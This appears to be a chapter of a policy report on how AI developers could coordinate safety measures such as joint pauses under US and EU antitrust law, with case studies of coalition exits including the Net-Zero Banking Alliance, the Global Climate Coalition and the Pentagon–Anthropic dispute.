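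Any penalty can discourage the honesty that inspection depends on. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to regulators, competitors or lawsuits. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI body could likewise forgive a developer that reported a flaw within ten days and fixed it on time, and reserve its largest penalties for one that hid a flaw.

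## Keeping cooperation within competition law

A strict safety body can closely resemble a cartel. Its members compete for the same customers, yet they agree on when they may sell their products, watch one another for cheating and punish it. In the United States, governments, customers and rivals can sue over such an agreement under antitrust law. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

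### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so courts have developed two main tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies them to AI developers.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did more good than harm. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes.

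Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also benefited competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. The choice of test often decides the case. If five developers agreed to a month of testing before each release, they could argue under the rule of reason that the tests had improved their products, but a court applying the per se rule would not consider that argument.

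Safety is a weak defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would probably fare no better if they argued that competition itself makes AI dangerous. They would have a stronger argument if they said that their joint work helps the market, for example by letting a hospital compare models on a common test before buying one. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies, but he would not count on it.

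### Which activities carry the most risk

The ratings in this table are rough, and a body's lawyers should check them against the rulings themselves.

| Activity | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerability reports | Low | Including prices, customers or release dates |
| Setting common test standards | Low to moderate | Letting some competitors design a test that others will fail |
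| Refusing to deal with non-members | Moderate to high | Withholding something they need in order to compete |
| Agreeing to delay a release or training run | High | Making the delay binding on several competitors |

**Vulnerability reports.** In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the statement covered information including threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or strategic plans. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement similarly excludes ordinary commercial information. Reports about dangerous capabilities need more care, because rivals who learn that an unreleased model can break into computer networks also learn how far its developer has got. The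 Forum's staff could remove product names and launch dates before passing on such reports.

**Common standards.** Courts usually apply the rule of reason to technical standards, but companies can abuse the process of setting them. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring, who said plastic pipe was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving it. The proposal failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust immunity for lobbying did not cover this conduct. The planned Standards Authority would risk a similar antitrust claim if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone wrote a test that Meta later had to pass. An independent majority on the board that approves the tests would make such a claim harder to prove.

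**Refusals to deal.** A company can usually choose its customers, but competitors who agree to shut someone out may be running an illegal boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply fuel for it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. In 1985, the court limited automatic illegality mainly to boycotts by groups that have market power or control something competitors need. Computing power might well qualify. If Google and Amazon agreed to withhold it from a developer that had failed a test, they would face much greater legal risk than if each had decided alone.

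An agreement to delay releasing models resembles the output limits that courts treat as illegal per se, without weighing the reasons for them. Agreements that slow research can also be challenged. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The case ended in a settlement, so it set no binding rule. The carmakers had allegedly delayed a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying one they considered dangerous. A court that applied the per se rule might never consider that difference.

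### Four ways to coordinate a pause

The most detailed plan for a joint pause dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other developers would then hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. All would wait while someone investigated and added safeguards, and resume only once the models met a safety threshold. The plan has four versions:

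1. **Voluntary pausing.** Developers publish their test results and decide for themselves whether to pause, under public pressure.
2. **A pausing agreement.** Developers sign a contract with one another, with financial penalties and an independent arbitrator.
3. **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when any model fails.
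4. **A legal requirement.** The law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator decides when work can resume.

Felstead sees little antitrust risk in the first version, because a company that acts alone has made no agreement. The fourth is safe because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He considers the second very risky, because a court could treat it as an ordinary agreement to limit output.

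The main disagreement is about the third version. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, "imagine" that separate contracts with a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum would avoid the problem. Felstead thinks such contracts are easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one developer's failed test would stop another's work. An independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.

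Felstead's argument is stronger. Two recent cases about hotel prices show that companies can't rely on an intermediary to protect them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casinos that used the same pricing software. The plaintiffs alleged that each casino knew its competitors were also giving the software private data, and the court found this enough for a plausible claim of conspiracy. A year earlier, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case from Las Vegas. Developers that signed with a mutual auditor would know that their competitors had signed too, since the plan depends on it.

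Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that companies could misuse a pause. A leading developer might trigger one dishonestly to hold its competitors back, and a trailing developer might want one to catch up. They favour open testing and whistleblower protection as safeguards. Setting the thresholds before anyone knows which company's model will be tested first would also help.

Even a voluntary pause can become legally risky if companies make it conditional on one another. In 2026, Anthropic published an essay saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. That statement is unilateral, but if a competitor publicly accepted the condition, a plaintiff could call the exchange an agreement. Felstead finds a similar difficulty in OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project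 that is close to building artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

In April 2026, well before anyone asked for a waiver, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said the division monitored information-sharing and collaboration among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was responding to a question about a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

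In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he described this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that new rules would keep smaller competitors out while the exemption let the leaders stop competing with one another, a combination he called "moat-digging".

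Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Chris Lehane, the company's head of global policy, said it had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Two former Biden administration officials, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, also saw no need for an exemption. Hanley and Rao went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and called the request a ruse. Cohere, which had accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel, also objected.

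The two sides were partly talking about different activities. OpenAI was probably right that existing law lets companies discuss attacks and test one another's models. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. But Amodei also wanted developers to slow down together. A waiver would make the most difference for that activity, and Ferguson's suspicion is also most reasonable there.

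On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the xAI business) on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claimed that Amodei's essay and the other leaders' approving same-day replies amounted to an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories called for government support for a global slowdown. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

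Public approval of an idea is weak evidence of a commitment, and the subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement deprived them of something. In another case brought by consumers in 2026, a federal judge rejected claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. But Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, and a plaintiff could try to present that as part of a joint plan. Companies that slow down independently should therefore record their reasons. No ruling on the subscribers' claims was known by early December 2026.

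The Justice Department was more open to cooperation than Ferguson. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of its antitrust division, said on 17 September that it was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern and said that none had asked. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, so they may have contacted him later or gone to other officials.

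Neither agency is known to have issued new guidance on joint AI safety work by early December. On 3 December, the Justice Department published a memo on companies' use of AI, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it mainly as a reminder of companies' duties under current law.

### What legal protection a body could get

The quickest option is to request a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't state its intentions. The reply covers only the department's current intentions, and a private plaintiff or a state attorney general can still sue. Felstead suggests that laboratories may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain. Still, a favourable letter about a testing arrangement would help reassure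 nervous directors, and a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

New guidelines would help more companies at once. The FTC and the Justice Department issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, withdrew them in December 2024, and have since opened a joint inquiry into the subject. The old guidelines included safe zones for groups with no more than 20% of a market, or for joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. The leading AI developers would have struggled to meet either condition.

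The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers stronger protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standards work. Successful antitrust plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses, but participants that notify the government in time can limit their liability to the actual losses. Joint red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, would probably qualify. An agreement to delay releases probably would not, because the Act excludes most restrictions on how participants market or distribute their products. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses that have specific safety triggers, a time limit and outside review.

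The planned Standards Authority might not qualify as a standards organisation under this law. Three competitors writing rules by themselves would struggle to meet the definition, which requires open procedures, a balance of interests, consensus and a right of appeal. Broader membership would help the Authority meet it, as well as bringing a political benefit. Even if the Authority qualified, the law would not automatically protect the companies that take part.

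A statutory exemption would give the most certainty. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Congress gave the Act an expiry date and has extended it only for short periods, so a body should check that it is still in force. Felstead supports a draft bill that would similarly exempt sharing information or assistance about the risks of frontier models, while still letting the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The bill would suit the Frontier Model Forum well, but its wording does not clearly cover a joint pause.

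Government direction is the safest basis for a pause. A law could require developers to stop at a certain threshold, and developers could lobby for it together, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. The president could instead use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

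Informal government encouragement does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and approved. The White House accord has no legal force, so it would give its signatories little protection if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

American protections would not help in the European Union, where Article 101 of the main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Alaga and Schuett warn that even communication about plans to pause could breach it. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. That defence might cover joint testing but would be harder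 to apply to a pause. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. According to Fladgate, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has promised to invite frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support slower development, but the invitation would not exempt them from Article 101.

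### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

A lawsuit can destroy an organization long before a court decides whether the organization broke the law. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to help companies keep their ads away from harmful content. GARM wrote shared definitions of that content, and its members decided where to advertise. Many large advertisers left X after Elon Musk bought it.

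X sued the federation and several of its members in a Texas federal court on 6 August 2024, claiming they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. The federation denied wrongdoing, but announced two days later that it was closing GARM because the allegations had drained its resources. GARM reportedly had only two full-time staff. X dropped Unilever from the case that autumn after reaching an agreement with it, and later added other companies as defendants.

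In March 2026, a federal judge dismissed the suit, finding that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. By then GARM had been closed for about 19 months. These details come from public reports and need checking against the court's orders and any appeal. A month before the suit, a congressional committee had also accused GARM of organising boycotts, so legal costs were probably not the only reason it closed.

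Musk's SpaceXAI is a defendant in the subscribers' suit, while X, which belongs to the same group, was the plaintiff in the suit over GARM. The group has no reported role in the planned Standards Authority. If it lost customers because of the authority's standards, it would have an obvious motive to sue. It might not need to win, since GARM shut down before any court had ruled on X's suit.

The shared body is the least able to afford such a case. It has a small budget and few products to sell, and its members may stop paying if their lawyers advise them to distance themselves from it. An independent evaluator such as METR could be in a similar position if it acted as the mutual auditor, because a plaintiff could accuse it of organising the agreement.

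Antitrust damages also threaten small developers more than large ones. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for AI services, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made a year's subscription worth 10% less. They would lose $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. Plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, which generally can't make the others contribute. Google's parent could pay with less than 0.2% of its 2025 revenue, and Anthropic could pay from its cash, but a developer with $200 million in sales could not survive it. Even a company that expects to win may settle early to avoid that risk. The remaining defendants would then face a larger share of the costs, and the company that settled would no longer need them as allies.

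Before anyone sues, a body's members could put enough money for several years of legal costs into a separate fund and agree to cover claims against the auditor.

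## Foreseeing where outside pressure will split the members

Outsiders can make it expensive to belong to a safety body. For example, they can sue members, governments can cancel contracts, customers can buy elsewhere, and investors can sell their shares. This pressure seldom costs every member the same amount, so one can often predict which members will leave first.

### Predicting the order of exit

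The prediction uses the dependence map and the stability test:

1. Name the outsider and what it can withhold. "The US government" is too broad, because a Pentagon contract and an export licence matter to different companies.
2. Estimate each member's exposure, which is its loss if the outsider acts multiplied by the chance that the outsider will act.
3. Estimate how much of that loss the member would avoid by leaving.
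4. Compare this amount with what the member gains by staying.
5. Take out the member with the largest shortfall, recalculate what the others gain by staying, and repeat until nobody would leave.

A member leaves when

r × p × L > G

where L is the loss, p the chance that the outsider acts, r the share of the expected loss that leaving would remove, and G the gain from staying. Suppose a company has $500 million in government contracts and sees a 20% chance of losing them because of its membership. Its expected loss is $100 million. If leaving would remove three-quarters of the risk, the company avoids $75 million by going, and it will go unless membership is worth more than that.

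A small penalty can end a body's work even if most members could bear it. In the earlier example of three unequal firms, A and B formed a stable pair in which A gained 0.4 and B gained 0.2. If a government imposes a penalty of 0.3 on each for staying, A still gains 0.1, but B loses 0.1 and leaves. Without B, A would lose 1 by restraining itself and get back only 0.7, so it stops as well.

A could pay B to stay. If the penalty is 0.3 each, B needs 0.1 to stay, which is all A has left. If it is 0.25 each, B needs only 0.05, and A can pay that from its remaining 0.15. The pair can therefore survive penalties that total less than their joint gain of 0.6, but only if the firm that suffers less helps the one that suffers more.

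The fifth step matters most when members join mainly to work with one another. Suppose four companies each gain $10 million a year for every other member, and outside pressure costs them $35 million, $25 million, $15 million and $5 million a year while they stay. With four members, each gains $30 million, so only the first company leaves. The other three then gain $20 million each, which is less than the second company's cost, so it leaves too. That cuts the third company's gain to $10 million, so it also leaves, and the fourth ends up alone. If the first company's cost had been $29 million, all four would have stayed.

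Exposure is only one possible reason for an exit, and each of the main explanations should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The members with most at stake leave first, keep most of their policies, and the pressure on them eases |
| Conviction | Leavers object to the body's aims or rules, and their own policies differ from it |
| Home jurisdiction | Companies from one country leave together, whatever their individual exposure |
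| Imitation | Exits closely follow those of large rivals, even among companies with little exposure |

The explanations can overlap. In the four-company example, the third member makes its own calculation, but it leaves only because the first two did, so it might look like an imitator.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) was a UN-sponsored group of banks that promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025) reports that members had to set five-year targets and report in detail on their plans to meet them. The alliance began with 43 banks in April 2021 and had nearly 150 at its peak, TerraDaily reported.

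Republican officials in the United States claimed that these joint targets broke antitrust law and amounted to a boycott of oil and gas companies. Texas could withhold contracts with its public bodies, and its attorney general, Ken Paxton, warned that membership might prevent banks from signing them, as Texas Scorecard's *Attorney General Paxton* reports.

An early warning came in 2022, when JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley threatened to leave the alliance's umbrella body unless it cut ties with a stricter UN campaign, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why a Net-Zero Pledge Nets Zero Progress*. The banks reportedly feared that the campaign's demand to phase out fossil fuel finance would conflict with laws in Republican states. Both stayed for another two years, until Donald Trump's re-election made that risk more serious.

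The table gives the main exits after the election, mostly from the timelines in ESG Dive and ClimaTalk's *Dropouts*.

| Country | Banks | When they left |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan | 6 December 2024 to 7 January 2025 |
| Canada | The six largest banks | January 2025 |
| Australia | Macquarie | February 2025 |
| Japan | Sumitomo Mitsui, Nomura and three others | From March 2025 |
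| Netherlands | Triodos | April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | HSBC, then Barclays | July and August 2025 |
| Switzerland | UBS | August 2025 |

The departures in December and January alone removed 22% of the members' combined assets, according to ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks’ climate ambitions?*.

**Exposure** explains the first wave well. Republican state officials had been investigating all six American banks, and leaving brought quick relief. When Wells Fargo left, Paxton announced that Texas would end its review of the bank and let public bodies do business with it, as Rives (2024) reported the same day. He later ended his investigations of Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan too, and the remaining members could see the benefit of leaving.

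The banks gave no official explanation, according to Climate Home's *The world's biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis*, so their motives are partly guesswork. People familiar with their discussions said the banks wanted shelter from political pressure, according to The Star's *Wall Street's top banks quit key alliance* (2025). Most of the six also kept their climate targets, which suggests they had not suddenly changed their minds. But all six were among the 20 largest lenders to fossil fuel companies, according to a study cited in BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. Keeping a distant target may not have required them to change much.

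Another reason, according to a campaigner quoted by Mongabay, was that the alliance was about to require detailed transition plans and banks in several countries were growing reluctant. Stricter duties would have reduced what every bank gained by staying. They don't explain why six American banks left within five weeks, just before a hostile president took office, but they may explain why relatively modest threats were enough to make them leave.

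**Home jurisdiction** and exposure are hard to separate as explanations for why the six large American banks left, because all six shared both. A few small American banks, including Amalgamated Bank, reportedly stayed after the large ones left, which suggests that exposure mattered more. Whether they stayed is worth checking against archived lists, because the alliance removed its membership list from its website.

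European banks allow a better comparison, and among them too, exposure to the United States seems to have mattered. HSBC, Barclays and UBS, which all had large American businesses, had left the alliance by August 2025, and a person close to it expected EU banks with large American businesses to follow. Banks in the Netherlands and the Nordic countries were among its firmest supporters, according to Insurance Journal (2025). But BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Santander also do business in the United States and had not left by then. EU law required the bloc to reach net zero, and BNP was reluctant to make headlines by leaving. C2ES's *The State of Net Zero Finance* (2025) also contrasts rising political risk for American banks with steadier regulation in Europe.

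Leaving also had consequences for European banks. HSBC lost several environmentally minded customers after it left, and the Church of England's pension board questioned both HSBC and Barclays about their exits. European banks had to weigh pressure from American officials against pressure from their own customers and shareholders.

Banks became more likely to imitate one another as the exits spread. Sumitomo Mitsui cited "international trends" when it left, according to ESG Today's *Sumitomo Mitsui Becomes First Japanese Bank to Exit Net Zero Banking Alliance*. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Nomura instead cited changing rules and economic conditions in the regions where it operates. In Canada, five banks announced their exits at almost the same time, including National Bank of Canada, which does much less business in the United States than TD or Bank of Montreal.

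Barclays gave the clearest account of how one exit leads to another when it said that NZBA "no longer has the membership to support our transition". European executives had valued the alliance partly for the access it gave them to other banks, so each departure made membership less valuable to those that remained, as in the four-company example.

**Conviction** explains a few exits, mostly by banks that found the alliance too lax. GLS Bank of Germany left in 2023 over a report that most members were still financing fossil fuel projects in Africa. In April 2025, the alliance dropped its requirement to align lending with a limit of 1.5°C of warming, and Triodos left the same day because the new standard was too weak. A body that relaxes its rules to keep exposed members can lose its most committed ones. The alliance also failed to keep some of the exposed members, as HSBC, Barclays and UBS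 left anyway. OakNorth, a British bank that left in 2023 because it lacked the staff, fits none of the four explanations.

Two studies measured how investors reacted, although neither set out to explain the order in which banks left. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that leaving had no clear effect on a bank's share price on average, though American banks tended to do better than others. The remaining members' shares fell on several exit dates. *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) also found no significant effect from exits. Founding members' shares had fallen by an average of 2% when they joined, which suggests that investors expected the promises to cost the banks money.

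If leaving had saved a bank from a serious loss, its shares might have been expected to rise, unless investors had already expected the exit. The threatened penalties may instead have been small compared with the bank's profits. That would still be consistent with exposure, because a small penalty can drive out a large bank if the bank gains even less by staying.

On 27 August 2025, the alliance paused its work and asked its members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance, according to its notice (UNEP FI, 2025). On 3 October it announced that they had agreed and that it would close immediately (Reuters, *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). In mid-August it still had 125 members, more than four-fifths of its peak. But the banks that had left were some of the largest, and the others had joined partly to work with them, so the number of members was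 a poor guide to the alliance's strength.

### The Global Climate Coalition

Public pressure can also drive companies out of a group that opposes regulation. The Global Climate Coalition (GCC), an American lobby group founded in 1989, fought limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Its members included oil, car, chemical and electricity companies. Campaigners wanted them to leave, and customers could punish any company on the membership list.

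The chemical company DuPont left before BP became the first large oil company to leave. The Climate Investigations Center dates BP's exit to 1996, while Down To Earth's *A business group critical of the Kyoto Treaty loses yet another member* gives 1998. Sources also disagree on whether Shell left in 1997 or 1998, but all of them put these exits well before the next wave, which began with Ford in December 1999. Dunn's *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out* reports that DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, General Motors and Southern Company, the largest American electricity company, had also left by mid-March 2000.

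The exposure explanation fits the carmakers and some of the oil companies, since they sold well-known brands directly to the public. Internal documents collected by the Climate Investigations Center record fears about bad publicity after BP's exit. edie's *The stage is set for US to resume leadership* reports that Ford called membership "something of an impediment" to its environmental aims. The coalition's director, Glenn Kelly, disapproved of the pressure but agreed that it had worked. He blamed a campaign of misinformation by environmental groups, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Businesses take 'greener' stand on global warming*.

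Most of the companies that left the coalition later kept their positions on climate policy. Texaco restated its opposition to the Kyoto Protocol when it left, and Ford and DaimlerChrysler said that leaving did not mean they supported the treaty's binding limits, edie reported. These companies still agreed with much of the coalition's policy but no longer wanted to be associated with its reputation.

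BP offers the best evidence that a company acted from conviction. It argued that companies should consider climate policy before the science was certain, and it later set a target for its own emissions. But public opinion was also among its reasons, since it said the moment to act comes when the possibility of climate change is "taken seriously by the society of which we are part".

Exposure to customers does not explain every member's decision. Southern Company sold most of its electricity in places where households couldn't choose another supplier, yet it left within months of Ford. It more likely left because it was copying other companies or because the coalition had become less useful. Exxon stayed, even though it had petrol stations across Europe and America. Its chief executive publicly doubted the science of climate change, and that conviction probably mattered more than the company's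 exposure to customers.

Home jurisdiction helps explain the order in which the oil companies left. BP and Shell were based in Europe, where support for the treaty was stronger, and they left before any large American oil company. Jurisdiction explains less about the other companies, since DuPont was American and left before either of them, and Ford left before the German-based DaimlerChrysler.

Leaving had also become easier. Twenty-one large corporations had joined a rival business council that accepted the need to address climate change. Texaco said it wanted to speak for itself through other broad-based organisations. What a member gains by staying depends on its best alternative, so a new rival group can reduce that gain even if nobody threatens the members.

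In 2000, the coalition limited its membership to trade associations, and it closed in early 2002, after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol. These dates come from histories of the coalition and should be checked against its own records.

In 2010, BP's American business left the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition that supported climate legislation, along with ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar. The companies said that they still favoured a greener economy but that the proposed laws treated them unfairly, according to TerraDaily's *Companies leave US climate coalition*. BP had earlier left a coalition that fought climate rules. Its general views on climate would have been a worse guide to its behaviour than what it stood to lose from each membership.

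### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed which AI developers would keep a safety limit when a powerful customer told them to drop it. The dispute was not about leaving a shared body, because the developers had no joint agreement on military use.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Amodei three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the timeline that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes from a court opinion. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply-chain risk,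 and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The other three developers with similar contracts responded differently. Their entries in this table come from company statements and press reports and should be checked against the contracts, most of which are not public.

| Developer | Government business | Terms it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pentagon contract worth up to $200m | Any use except the two it banned |
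| OpenAI | Pentagon contract worth up to $200m | Lawful uses, with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Google | Similar Pentagon contract, plus government cloud work | Reportedly any lawful use |
| xAI | Similar Pentagon contract, plus SpaceX's launches | All lawful uses |

The four contracts had similar ceilings, so their size cannot explain why the companies responded differently. Other government business helps explain why xAI agreed before Anthropic's deadline, since its owner, SpaceX, earns large sums from NASA and the Pentagon. It explains less about OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, had no other large government business to protect but accepted terms within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

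A difference in conviction fits the split between OpenAI and Anthropic better, though the two partly agreed. OpenAI said its agreement protected much the same limits, and it later added wording on surveillance. Anthropic did not believe that the Pentagon's language would protect those limits. Home jurisdiction cannot explain the split, since all four companies are American. OpenAI was not simply imitating a rival either, because Anthropic had just refused. OpenAI also stood to gain work that Anthropic was losing, and any estimate of who will leave first should include that reward.

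The value of Anthropic's contract was also a poor measure of the company's exposure. A supply-chain designation allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so it also threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies. In March, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. That would be at least ten times the contract's maximum value. Estimates of exposure should therefore include what else the outsider can do after cancelling the contract.

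**Support from rivals.** Sam Altman publicly opposed the designation even as OpenAI took on more military work. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to keep Anthropic's two limits, and more than 30 of them supported Anthropic in court. Microsoft, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, also backed it in court. No rival is known to have turned down Pentagon work to support Anthropic. Filing a legal brief requires little sacrifice, and the Pentagon could replace Claude as long as one capable competitor was willing to sell.

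If the four developers had already shared a rule on military use, xAI would probably have been the first to abandon it. Its exit would also have reduced what the others gained by staying, because a limit on autonomous weapons protects fewer people if the Pentagon can buy the same capability elsewhere. One member might keep following the rule out of conviction, but the shared rule could still collapse.

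The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation separately. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

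The majority accepted that Anthropic might act with noble intentions. But it held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block missions. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

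Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, but the majority's reasoning is a concern for any safety body because almost every safeguard is a restriction that a developer builds into its model. A government could use similar reasoning against a member just for following a shared rule.

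On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was known by early December.

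Anthropic waited nearly six months for the California ruling and still didn't escape the penalty. Few members of a safety body could count on a court to help them before they had to decide whether to leave. Anthropic was able to wait, but a smaller developer with the same convictions might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

### How a government-backed AI standards body stalled

Pressure can also prevent a body from forming, as with the government-backed version of the planned Standards Authority. 李 blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang for stalling the White House's draft order, while Stan says the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both explanations could be true, since the executives may have influenced officials.

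Both accounts rely on the same article, so they are not independent evidence. Congress was also making little progress before the November elections, and the White House was not pushing for new AI rules, so the order might have stalled even if Zuckerberg and Huang had said nothing.

No report suggests that either company threatened to withhold anything. Nvidia did not need to use its power as a chip supplier if an administration already wary of regulation was willing to listen. A dependence map would therefore have helped little to predict this setback. It would have been more useful to ask which companies stood to lose from a compulsory body and had access to the officials drafting the order.

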